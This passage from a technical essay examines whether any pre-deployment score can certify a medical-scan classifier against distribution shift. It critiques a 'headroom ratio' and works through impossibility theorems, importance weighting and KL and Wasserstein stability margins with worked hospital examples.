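| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.794 | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.764 | 6% |
| 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.18 | 0.739 | 52% |

The fitted curve gives all three systems a 53% chance of collapse. That is about right for the third, nine times too high for the second and very wrong for the first. The main reason is the last term of the formula, which multiplies U by K. This term reduces accuracy much more when both are high than when only one is, and adding U to K doesn't capture that difference.

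This is a problem for monitoring as well as for certification. Suppose a system starts in the second row and drifts to the third as its environment becomes more predictable but its constraints tighten. Its chance of collapse rises from 6% to 52%, but the ratio stays the same.

A higher threshold would be safe in this simulated world. With C fixed at 1, any ratio of at least 1.37 keeps the chance of collapse at or below 1%, whatever the mix of U and K. However, this threshold would reject the first system in the table, which almost never collapses. Finding it also requires solving the accuracy formula for the worst mix of U and K, and nobody has such a formula for a real classifier.

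Even 1.37 works only while C stays fixed, because the formula has no term for C. If C rises to 1.8 in the third system, the ratio becomes 2.12, but the chance of collapse is still 52%. This test may be unfair if Reinertsen wrote the formula for a constant capacity. Still, the missing term means that the first simulation provides no evidence that capacity protects against collapse. The controller works by raising C, so its benefit must come from some other link between capacity and collapse that the third simulation assumes.

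### How much of the result is built in?

One objection to the first simulation is that low ratios were bound to coincide with collapse, because when U and K rise, its formula lowers accuracy and the ratio also falls.

Reinertsen concedes much of this. The preprint describes the fitted curve and the threshold as properties of the experimental framework, not universal constants, and it leaves open how C, U and K relate to anything in a real AI system. In Reinertsen's defence, the formula doesn't contain the ratio. It gives U and K different weights, multiplies them together and adds noise, so a single curve wasn't guaranteed to fit well.

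But this defence limits what the simulation can show. When accuracy follows the ratio closely, it does so because the simulation was designed that way. Otherwise, the ratio gives the wrong probabilities, as in the table. Such a simulation can show that the idea is coherent and that the code works, but not that real systems behave the same way, because it assumes how its simulated systems behave.

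The concession also makes the preprint's advice harder to apply. Reinertsen calls keeping IHR above the threshold a plausible engineering objective for deployed systems, but if 1.19 is a property of the simulation, a hospital would have to find its own threshold. That would require records of many systems that had collapsed and many that hadn't, with C, U and K measured beforehand in each.

### Capacity in what units?

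Reinertsen names how to measure C, U and K as the most pressing open problem. The definition gives no basis for preferring one measure over another. For the hospital's classifier, C could plausibly be the number of parameters, the accuracy on hard cases or the number of scans it can process in an hour. U could be the variety of scanners or the entropy of the diagnoses, and K could be a time limit or a shortage of memory.

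The beam in the previous section has the same safety factor in tonnes as in kilonewtons, but the headroom ratio changes with the choice of units unless C, U and K share one. Entropy can be measured in bits or nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If only U is an entropy, switching from bits to nats raises the ratio of the second system in the table from 1.18 to 1.65 and that of the third from 1.18 to 1.39, so the second looks safer. If only K is an entropy, the same switch gives 1.20 and 1.39, so the third looks safer. The choice of unit therefore determines which system ranks higher and whether either one passes.

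Reinertsen calls the ratio dimensionless, but that doesn't establish that C, U and K are comparable. JCGM's *kind of quantity*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, explains that two quantities can have the same dimension without being of the same kind, and that only quantities of the same kind are comparable. Energy and the moment of a force have the same dimension, but by convention they are different kinds of quantity. The entry also treats a number of objects and a mass fraction as different kinds, though both are pure numbers. Rescaling C, U and K to run from 0 to 1 would therefore not make them comparable.

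The sum U + K has the same problem. Flater (2019), in *Defining ‘kind of quantity’*, a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses adding a wavelength to a radius. The two can be added as lengths, but this treats the differences between them as immaterial for the purpose at hand, and whether that is appropriate depends on the context. Adding U to K similarly treats the differences between uncertainty and constraints as immaterial. Reinertsen's own accuracy formula contradicts this, since a unit of U reduces accuracy more than a unit of K does, and the two together reduce it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

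A ratio for machine learning is still possible. Civil aviation sets quantitative safety objectives for aircraft, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an initial method for translating them into requirements for a machine learning component. One resulting quantity is the probability that the component fails to detect an object in a single image. The requirement and the performance are then both probabilities of the same event, so their ratio has a clear meaning, at least for the images used to measure the performance.

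As of October 2026, there appear to be no published replies to the headroom ratio and no tests of it on a real system. Work on other warning signals suggests what such a test could reveal. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Signals from the model's internal layers discriminated well in retrospect, but in clean runs, without any shift, warnings still started between 3.32 and 6.05 times per episode, depending on the signal. The warnings were short and active for less than 5% of the time, but an operator would have had to deal with several false alarms per episode. The researchers had also used these runs to set the alarm threshold, so the figures are a calibration check, not an independent test. Reinertsen's simulations do not show how often the headroom ratio would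 raise a false alarm in practice.

### A ratio in tasks per minute

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) studies a system in which capacity and demand do share a unit. An algorithm gives each incoming task a risk score, handles the low-risk tasks itself, and queues the rest for human reviewers. The algorithm's reliability drifts between several states, and in the worse states the same risk score goes with a higher expected cost of error.

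The organisation sets a limit on the expected cost of the errors it will accept from the algorithm. In each state θ, this limit implies a minimum rate λ_min(θ) at which tasks must go to the reviewers. If π_θ is the long-run share of time that the system spends in state θ, the average workload that people must handle is:

$$\Lambda_{\text{req}} = \sum_\theta \pi_\theta\,\lambda_{\min}(\theta)$$

The reviewers' capacity is mμ, where m is the number of reviewers and μ is the rate at which each one works. Both Λ_req and mμ are in tasks per minute. Wang and Rachev prove that if the workload is below capacity, some policy meets the safety limit and keeps the average queue finite. If it exceeds capacity, either the queue grows without bound or the organisation breaks the safety limit.

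The critical value of mμ/Λ_req is therefore 1. It doesn't have to be fitted to data, because a queue grows whenever work arrives faster than it is completed. Mistakes are also easier to catch when capacity and demand share a unit. In the paper's numerical example, five reviewers each handle 1.2 tasks a minute, which makes 6 in total, but the paper gives 7.5.

Some of their other quantities, such as errors, labour and delay, differ in kind. Wang and Rachev convert all of these into expected monetary loss and then add them up. Putting a price on a late diagnosis is contentious, but the price is at least written down, so critics can dispute it. The headroom ratio has no equivalent conversion.

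The workload ratio's guarantee is fairly limited, however. Suppose 100 scans an hour arrive at the hospital. Normally 20 of them need a person's full attention, but 80 do when the classifier has drifted. If drift is present a fifth of the time, the average workload is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 scans an hour. With staff who can read 40 an hour, the ratio is 1.25, so the theorem guarantees a finite queue. But during a five-hour spell of drift, the backlog grows by 40 scans an hour and reaches 200, which takes ten hours to clear once the drift ends. A patient with a bleed could therefore wait for hours even though staff can handle the average workload.

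The result also depends on Wang and Rachev's assumption that human review is perfect and constant. They suggest that later work consider reviewers who slow down or become less accurate as the backlog grows. Most importantly for distribution shift, someone has to list the drift states in advance and know how often each occurs and how serious the classifier's errors are in it. An unlisted state adds nothing to Λ_req, however many errors the classifier makes in it.

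## Can any number computed before deployment cover a shift nobody has specified?

No number computed before deployment can cover every possible shift. The proof compares two deployments that look identical before the hospital switches on the classifier but have very different error rates afterwards.

### The two-worlds argument

Suppose 40% of the hospital's scans will come from a type of scanner not used in testing. The other 60% look just like the test scans, and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, as it did in testing. The hospital already has plenty of images from the new scanner, but no radiologist has labelled them.

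In the good world, the classifier is right about every scan from the new scanner, so its overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0% = 3%. In the bad world, it is wrong about all of them, so its overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100% = 43%.

Everything the developer can examine is the same in both worlds. The labelled test data include no scans from the new scanner, so they don't depend on the correct answers for those scans. The unlabelled images are the same, and the classifier's parameters, answers and stated confidence are too, because they depend only on the training data and the images. Any score computed from all this must therefore be the same in both worlds, whatever the formula.

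Suppose the hospital issues a certificate whenever the score exceeds some threshold, and that this happens with probability p in the good world. It also happens with probability p in the bad world, where the error rate is 43% and the certificate is false. A certificate with 95% confidence can be false at most 5% of the time, so p is at most 5%. The rule is therefore useless, because it must reject the classifier at least 95% of the time even in the good world.

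A larger margin doesn't help. With a test error of 1%, and so a naive margin of 10, the two error rates would be 0.6% and 40.6%. What matters more is the share u of deployment scans that come from the new scanner. If the error on familiar scans is ε and the limit is L, the worst possible error rate is (1 − u)ε + u, which stays within the limit only if

$$u \le \frac{L-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

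For the hospital's classifier, u can be at most 5.3%. Reducing the test error to 1% raises this limit to 9.1%, and even reducing it to zero raises the limit only to 10%. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise gives an error bound that includes a measure of how far the two sets of inputs fail to overlap.

The argument still works if the two worlds are only nearly indistinguishable. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) applies it to models that list what they see in an image, to examine whether agreement between repeated runs can certify the list. Suppose the bad world contains one extra object, which each of K runs mentions with probability at most ϑ and which doesn't otherwise affect the output. The probability of any pattern of outputs then differs between the worlds by at most Kϑ. With ten runs and a 0.1% chance of a mention in each, a rule that accepts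 the complete list 95% of the time will accept the incomplete one at least 94% of the time.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) applies the same reasoning to training. Domain adaptation means building a classifier for one distribution mainly from labelled data from another. The learner gets labelled examples from P and any number of unlabelled inputs from Q, and must produce a classifier with low error on Q.

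Ben-David and colleagues examined three assumptions that might allow a classifier trained on P to work on Q. The first is covariate shift. The second is that classifiers of the kind being used cannot easily tell inputs from P and Q apart, as measured by a discrepancy d. The third is that a single classifier of that kind does well on both distributions, so the sum of its two error rates, λ, is small. Earlier work had shown that the error rates of any classifier of that kind on P and Q differ by at most d + λ, so if d and λ are both small, a classifier with low error on P also has low error on Q. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of these two conditions. If covariate shift holds but only one of d and λ is small, then for any learner and any sample sizes, there are cases where the classifier's error on Q is at least 50% with a probability of at least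 one half.

A small d isn't enough. Suppose inputs are closely and evenly spaced points on a line, with test inputs at the odd-numbered points and deployment inputs at the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains about the same share of each, so d is small. But no deployment input ever occurred in testing, so covariate shift holds whatever the labels at the even points are. Those labels could be all 1 or all 0. Whatever classifier the learner produces, its deployment error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

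Covariate shift also holds in both of the hospital's worlds, because no test label conflicts with any label on a new-scanner image. It would help little if such images had a tiny probability of appearing in testing, since a test set of ordinary size would probably contain none. The developer can estimate d from unlabelled images, but λ includes an error rate on Q, so calculating it requires deployment labels or another assumption.

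A hospital, however, usually wants to know the error rate of a classifier it already has rather than train a new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assuming that the developer knows all of P and the exact distribution of inputs in Q, which is more than anyone would know in practice. They proved that even then, the developer can determine the error of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible Q(Y|X).

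When two versions of Q(Y|X) remain possible, the proof constructs a classifier that, wherever they disagree, gives an answer that is less likely under the first version than under the second. Its error is therefore higher under the first version, and the data can't show which version is true. The word "arbitrary" is important because the error of a particular classifier may be known even when the labels aren't. For example, someone might know that exactly half its answers on the new scanner are wrong, but not which half. That wouldn't give a general certificate, because a threshold has to work for every model.

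So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data, including the practical estimator that Garg and colleagues propose, works for every kind of shift. They illustrate this with a case where either covariate shift or label shift could have changed the inputs. The hospital could face the same problem. With the figures from the earlier trauma unit example, its classifier flags 86% of urgent scans, 4% of the others and 12.2% of all test scans. Suppose it flags 45% of scans in deployment, and nobody can measure anything else about the images.

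Under label shift, the rise in flagged scans to 45% means that half the scans are now urgent, since 0.5 × 86% + 0.5 × 4% = 45%. As in the trauma unit, the error rate is then 9%, which is within the limit. Under covariate shift, a flagged scan still has a 29.5% chance of being a false alarm, as in testing, and an unflagged scan still has a 1.6% chance of being urgent. The error rate is then 0.45 × 29.5% + 0.55 × 1.6% = 14%, which is over the limit. The hospital can't determine from its data which kind of shift has occurred, so it can't tell whether its error rate is within the limit.

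*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to classifiers that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. Two deployment distributions can produce the same unlabelled data but require different thresholds for including an answer. A rule that uses no deployment labels can be reliable in both only by returning needlessly large sets in one of them. This is a milder version of the hospital's problem, because the rule can stay valid by being less informative.

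*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that flag unusual inputs. If more inputs start to look unusual, either ordinary cases have drifted or outliers have arrived, and unlabelled data may not show which. Suppose outliers make up a share π of the inputs, and the program may raise false alarms on at most a share α of ordinary ones. The highest detection rate that any method without labels can then guarantee is

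$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

If π is 40% and α is 5%, this is about 12%, whereas a method with labels could detect every outlier in the same construction.

### Assumptions that exclude the bad world

The hospital only needs to know that the error rate on the new scanner is at most 17.5%, not its exact value, because 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 10%. Several assumptions could establish this bound or a similar one.

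Covariate shift is enough if the inputs overlap, meaning that every kind of scan found in deployment also occurs in testing with reasonable frequency. The developer can then weight each test scan by how much more common its kind is in deployment. This is importance weighting, and it rests on the identity

$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

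where p and q are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. For the new scanner p(x) is 0, so the weight doesn't exist and the bad world remains possible. The hospital would have to put some labelled scans from that scanner into the test.

Even with overlap, importance weighting can fail if the shift isn't a covariate shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but the deployment labels are randomly corrupted. If 10% of the hospital's labels were randomly flipped, the classifier's error rate would go from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. Every weight would still be 1, so importance weighting would still give 5%.

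The argument also fails under label shift, because label shift requires the scans in each class to look as they did in testing. A new type of scanner changes how they look, so the hospital couldn't assume label shift here. Where the assumption does hold, the unlabelled inputs are a mixture of the known classes in unknown proportions. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) studies how to estimate these proportions, which was the calculation behind the 45% flag rate above. The estimate works only if the classes look different enough. If the classifier flagged urgent and other scans equally often, the flag rate would be the same whatever their proportions.

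Some researchers use assumptions between these two. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) assumes "sparse joint shift", in which the labels and a few features may change together, but the distribution of the other features given the labels and those few features stays fixed.

We could also allow concept shift but limit its size. If the inputs stay the same and the probability of "urgent" given the scan changes by at most 3 percentage points on average, the error rate can rise by at most 3 points. The limit helps only where inputs overlap. For a classifier trained on one distribution and used on another, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound that adds twice the average change in the labels and twice the total variation distance between the inputs (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to any set of scans). If 40% of scans come from a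 new scanner, this distance is at least 0.4. The input term alone then adds at least 80 percentage points, so the bound is useless even without concept shift.

A smoothness assumption can limit the error rate on inputs that never occurred in testing. Suppose the error rate is 5% for all familiar scans and can rise by at most one percentage point per unit of distance from them. If every scan from the new scanner lies within ten units of a familiar one, its error rate is at most 15%, which is good enough. Ben-David's odd and even points violate this assumption because the labels can change completely between neighbours. For images, it is hard to choose how to measure distance. A new scanner may change nearly every pixel slightly without affecting the diagnosis, while a small bleed that does affect it may change only a few pixels.

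The most direct solution is to label some scans from deployment. If the error rate on the new scanner were 17.5% or more, the chance of the classifier getting 16 randomly chosen scans right would be at most 0.825^16, or 4.6%. So 16 labelled scans without a mistake would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 17.5%, treating the 5% on familiar scans as exact. No number of unlabelled scans could give that confidence. But a classifier with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test only 44% of the time, so the hospital would probably want a larger sample and a rule that tolerated a few errors.

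Stronger guarantees require more labels. To guarantee 90% coverage in each of 60 classes with 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' method needs at least 74 labelled deployment cases per class before it can set a finite threshold for every class.

### What reweighting costs

Suppose the new scanner did appear in testing, but only in 20 of 1,000 scans. It accounts for 2% of test scans and 40% of deployment scans, so each of those 20 scans gets a weight of 0.4/0.02 = 20. The other 980 each get a weight of 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61.

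The usual measure of what this costs is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{20\times 20^2+980\times 0.61^2}\approx 120$$

The hospital's 1,000 labelled scans give only about as much information as 120 would. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that this figure falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. If the hospital had one scan from the new scanner instead of 20, the figure would be about 6.

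Even an effective sample size of 120 is optimistic. If the classifier got one of the 20 scans wrong, its estimated error on the new scanner would be 5%, but the exact 95% interval would extend to about 25%. The overall error rate could then be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%. For 120 ordinary scans with the same 5% error, the interval would extend only to about 11%. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) calls the effective sample size a useful heuristic, which seems about right.

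Effective sample size would be a poor safety score, though. If none of the 1,000 test scans came from the new scanner, they would all have the same weight of 0.6, and the formula would give a perfect score of 1,000 even though the test contained no information about 40% of deployment. Checking whether the weights average about 1 would reveal the problem. Here they average 0.6, and the missing 0.4 is the share of deployment that the test doesn't cover.

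This calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the weights. They are easy to find when the type of scanner is the only relevant difference, but much harder when they depend on the whole image. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from Q, which are cheaper. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certify or Refuse* that, for classifiers that may decline to answer but must answer a minimum share of cases, a known upper limit on the weights isn't enough if the weights themselves are unknown.

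Reweighting also does harm when the covariate shift assumption is false. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The learner must choose a cut-off and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the test data is 0.7, which gets a tenth of the inputs wrong. If all deployment inputs lie above 0.9, that cut-off is always wrong in deployment, whereas reweighting moves it to 1, which is always right. But if the right answer above 0.9 has changed to 0 in deployment, which the learner cannot tell from its data, the original cut-off is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong.

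### Is the bad world realistic?

A classifier that labeled 95% of the scans from one scanner correctly and every scan from another incorrectly would be very strange, and the hospital could reasonably not worry much about that possibility.

The argument also holds in less extreme cases. Suppose the error rate on the new scanner is 5% in one world and 20% in the other. The overall error rates would be 5% and 11%, so one system is within the limit and the other is outside it, yet both get the same score. An error rate of 20% on unfamiliar equipment is plausible, given the survey of radiology algorithms mentioned earlier.

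Still, the theorems show only that a guarantee needs assumptions, not that failure is likely. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and Han and colleagues caution that their experiments don't show that every deployment will meet the worst case. A hospital may have good reasons to think the bad world is unlikely. Suppose the manufacturer has already moved similar classifiers to 20 new types of scanner, and the error rate on the new scanner stayed below 17.5% each time. If the next change is like the earlier ones, the hospital can be 95% confident that the chance of an error rate above 17.5% is at most 14%. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the history of scanner changes, not from the classifier's test score.

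Some evidence from another field suggests that real shifts are milder than the worst case. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined two projects that replicated earlier studies in new populations. Covariate shift alone explained little of the difference in results, and prediction intervals based on it alone were wrong too often. But the observable covariate shift often bounded the unobserved conditional shift, and intervals based on this relationship did better. These findings concern the size of measured effects, not classifier errors, so a hospital would need similar data on scanners before it could use such a bound.

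## For which shifts is a single number provably enough?

The hospital's naive margin of 2 provides a guarantee once the hospital states how far the mix of scans can change. The importance weight w of a kind of scan is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in testing, where scans with different correct answers count as different kinds. If w never exceeds c, the deployment error R_Q(h) is at most c times the test error R_P(h).

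A naive margin L/R_P(h) of at least c therefore keeps the error within the limit, and c is the same for every classifier. For example, a margin of 2 is enough whenever no kind of scan becomes more than twice as common in deployment.

This guarantee is crude. Urgent scans are five times as common in the trauma unit as in testing, so the hospital would need a margin of 5 there, although the classifier's actual error in the unit is 9%. A scanner that never appeared in testing has no finite w, so no margin is large enough. Better guarantees measure the shift differently or restrict what can shift.

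### The smallest shift that reaches the limit

In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) define a system's stability as the size of the smallest shift that raises its risk to the worst acceptable level. This resembles the Hasofer-Lind distance, the shortest distance from a beam's average state to failure, but stability is measured between probability distributions.

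They measure the size of a shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If there are finitely many kinds of case, with frequencies p_i in testing and q_i in deployment, it is

$$D(Q\|P)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For continuous data, the sum becomes the average over Q of the logarithm of the density ratio. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q includes cases that have zero probability under P. The stability of a model h at the limit L is then

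$$I_L(h)=\inf_Q\{D(Q\|P):R_Q(h)\ge L\}$$

Every shift smaller than a classifier's stability is safe by definition, because stability is the size of the smallest shift that brings the risk up to L. If the shift set contains all distributions with a divergence of at most ρ from P, any classifier with a stability of at least ρ stays within the limit on all of them. If the stability is below ρ, some distribution in the set reaches the limit, so requiring a stability of at least ρ doesn't reject classifiers needlessly.

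Searching through all distributions sounds impossible, but a classical result that Namkoong and colleagues use reduces the problem to a search over one number, λ:

$$I_L(h)=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda L-\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\big\}$$

For any Q and any λ ≥ 0, Jensen's inequality gives D(Q‖P) ≥ λR_Q(h) − ln E_P[e^{λℓ}]. A distribution with a risk of L or more must therefore have a divergence of at least λL − ln E_P[e^{λℓ}] for every λ ≥ 0. The exponential tilt of P attains the largest of these lower bounds. It multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^{λℓ}, so cases with greater loss become relatively more common.

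For the hospital, the loss is 1 for a misread scan and 0 otherwise. The tilt makes every misread scan twice as common and every other scan about 5% less common, which raises the error rate from 5% to 10%. Its divergence is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95}=0.021$$

The classifier's error rate is the only property of the classifier in this formula. When any shift is possible and the loss counts only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the stability margin therefore ranks classifiers exactly as the test error does. Classifiers with naive margins of 3 and 10 have stability margins of 0.046 and 0.144.

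The divergence also bounds the chance of a high error rate when there is no shift. If deployment scans came from P, the chance of an error rate of 10% or more among m of them would be at most e^{−0.021m}, or about one in a billion for 1,000 scans. This bound covers only chance variation under P, so it is not evidence about how likely a shift of 0.021 is.

### Declaring what can change

If the share of urgent scans rises from 10% to 17%, the divergence is 0.023, which already exceeds the margin of 0.021, although under label shift the classifier's error would only rise from 5% to 5.7%. The margin is so small because it has to hold even for a shift toward exactly the scans the classifier misreads, and few real changes in a hospital's patients would cause such a shift.

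Namkoong and colleagues therefore let the user choose variables Z, such as age or type of patient, whose distribution may change while the distribution of everything else given Z stays fixed. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the average loss at each value of Z instead of the loss on each case. The table shows this calculation for classifiers that all have a test error of 5%.

| Errors in testing | What may change | Stability margin | Where the error reaches 10% |
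|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, in any pattern | Frequencies of all kinds of case | 0.021 | Every misread scan is twice as common |
| 25% on a fifth of patients, none on the rest | Share of those patients | 0.105 | Their share is 40% |
| 14% on urgent scans, 4% on others | Share of urgent scans | 0.75 | Their share is 60%, up from 10% |
| 5% in both groups of patients | Shares of the two groups | Infinite | Never |

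In the second row, for example, the error is a quarter of the difficult group's share, so it reaches 10% when the share doubles from 20% to 40%. The divergence of that change is 0.4 ln 2 + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.105.

So classifiers with equal test errors can have very different margins, but only after somebody has declared a shift set. The infinite margin in the last row holds only for changes in the shares of those two groups. The same classifier might get 30% of scans wrong on one type of machine, and its margin would then be finite if the shift set also let the mix of machines change. Adding a variable to Z can lower the margin but never raise it, and the lowest possible margin for a classifier with a 5% error is 0.021.

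When only one share can change, the last column of the table is more useful than the margin. A hospital manager can compare "up to 60% urgent" with the admissions records, but few people have an intuition for a divergence of 0.75.

### Does the margin pick the right model?

Namkoong and colleagues tried their measure on the US National Health Interview Survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 building a model, for use in later years, to predict which low-income people have visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They let ten variables shift, including years of education, employment and home visits by health professionals, and set the limit at an error of 44%, about three times the test error.

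| Model | Test error | Stability margin |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (gradient-boosted trees) | 14.87% | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.71 |

Of the three models, LightGBM had the lowest test error and the smallest margin. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while the other two stayed accurate. It had relied too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed greatly over time. An analyst who looked only at test error would have chosen the worst model.

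However, the random forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years, even though its margin is much closer to LightGBM's. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that their measure may still be too cautious for such fine comparisons. The experiment supports using the margin to spot a fragile model, but not reading much into the margin's exact size.

A second experiment, on scheduling jobs in a queue, had a similar result. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had the lowest average cost in its training simulator, but a simple older rule had a slightly larger stability margin (0.236 against 0.225). The older rule was also more robust when Namkoong and colleagues simulated five kinds of change, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

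The margins in the health survey also depend on an estimate of the model's average error at each combination of the ten variables. Nobody observes this average, so the researchers trained another model to predict it. If that model smooths over a small group with many errors, the margin comes out too large. A certificate would also need a bound on this mistake.

### How much data the margin needs

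With right-or-wrong loss, sampling error poses no special problem. With 500 errors in 10,000 scans, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 5.4%, which lowers the margin from 0.021 to 0.016. If the same 5% error rate came from only 100 scans, the true margin could be zero.

Losses without an upper limit, such as the hours a patient waits for a diagnosis, are harder. Namkoong and colleagues studied losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, where α is the distribution's shape and σ the rate at which its tail falls off. They proved that over this class, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case error of the best possible estimator from n cases shrinks like

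$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sigma L}\right)}$$

The mean of the gamma distribution is α/σ, so the second exponent is the mean loss divided by the limit. If the limit is less than twice the mean, the estimator converges at the usual rate, and four times as much data halves the error. If the limit is four times the mean, the exponent is 1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A large naive margin thus makes the stability margin harder to measure, because the answer depends on rare cases with very large losses.

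The result assumes that the rate σ is known. If it isn't, Namkoong and colleagues show that no estimator's expected error can shrink faster than 1/ln n. At that rate, going from a thousand cases to a million would only halve the error.

### Inputs that never occurred in testing

Under the KL divergence, any distribution that includes scans from the new scanner in the two-worlds argument is infinitely far from the test distribution. No finite stability margin therefore covers the shift, whether the scanner produces 40% of the scans or one in a million.

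Namkoong and colleagues think this restriction matters little in practice, because they look mainly at the distribution of the loss, which often already covers a wide range of values. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but it doesn't help with certification. In the bad world, the error rate rises from 5% to 43%, which shifts the loss distribution by a finite divergence of 0.63. But when the loss is either 0 or 1, the error rate alone determines its distribution. Checking that the distribution has moved by less than 0.021 in the harmful direction therefore means checking that the error rate is below 10%, which is what the certificate was supposed to guarantee.

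Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is always finite, and their certificates treat the model as a black box. For right-or-wrong loss, the smallest harmful shift for the hospital is a Hellinger distance of 0.068. If 40% of scans come from a new scanner, the shift is 0.475, about seven times that. Having a finite distance doesn't help here, because the guarantee still has to allow for the bad world.

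### Measuring how far the images move

Other guarantees use a measure of how much the inputs themselves change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of scans is the smallest average distance that the scans in one must move to turn it into the other. By this measure, a new scanner that changes every image slightly causes a small shift, even if none of its images occurred in testing.

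Let r(x) be the classifier's error rate on scans that look like x. Suppose r changes by at most K per unit of distance (K is called its Lipschitz constant), and suppose covariate shift holds, so that r is the same function in testing and deployment. If one pairs each deployment scan with the test scan it came from, their error rates differ by at most K times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

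$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+K\,W(P_X,Q_X)$$

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs. The margin is now (L − R_P(h))/K, and the threshold is the largest distance in the shift set. The earlier smoothness example had K equal to one percentage point per unit, which gives the hospital's classifier a margin of 5 units. If the new scanner makes 40% of the scans and changes each image by at most ten units, the distance is at most 4 units, so the error rate is at most 9%.

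This certifies a scanner that was never tested. The only difficult part is bounding K. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a preprint by Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, proposes computing a bound from the model alone. It multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to the model's output by the sensitivity of the output to the input, and claims that this product bounds K whenever covariate shift holds.

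The proof has a gap because it compares the expected loss at two inputs as if the correct answers had the same distribution at both. For example, a program might call every scan "not urgent" when 5% of test scans are urgent and look different from the rest. Its output never changes, so the product is zero, and the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 5% under covariate shift of any size. But if the deployment scans all look like the urgent ones, the program is wrong every time. K has to include how quickly the correct answer changes from one image to the next, and nobody can calculate that from the model's parameters.

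The bound does hold if every test case keeps its correct answer while its image changes, as one of the preprint's own examples assumes. The model's sensitivity is then enough. That assumption differs from covariate shift. Suppose the new scanner blurs small bleeds, so that some urgent scans now look like healthy ones from the test. The patients are as ill as before, so the correct answers haven't changed. But an image that used to indicate a healthy patient no longer reliably does, so the covariate shift assumption fails.

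Gokavarapu and colleagues also give an example where a small Wasserstein distance is not enough on its own. The correct answer is 0 for all test inputs, and the program always answers 0. In deployment the inputs move by an arbitrarily small amount, but every correct answer becomes 1, so the error rate goes from 0% to 100%. This shows the need for an assumption about the labels. Gokavarapu and colleagues present it as a failure to control sensitivity, but the program is constant and has no sensitivity to control. Ben-David's odd and even points show the need for the other assumption, a limit on K.

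### Letting an adversary move the test cases

A right-or-wrong loss is awkward for these bounds because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the classifier's decision boundary. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a smooth loss instead. They imagine an adversary who can alter every case z₀ into some other case z, but pays a price γ for each unit of c(z, z₀), the cost of the change. The worst the adversary can do to one case, net of the price, is

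$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

For every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P, the expected loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ over the test distribution, and the best choice of γ makes this bound exact. Sinha and colleagues also prove that when P is known only from a sample, the bound holds with high probability once an extra error term is added. A hospital could use such a bound to limit the error rate by choosing a smooth loss that is at least 1 for every wrong answer.

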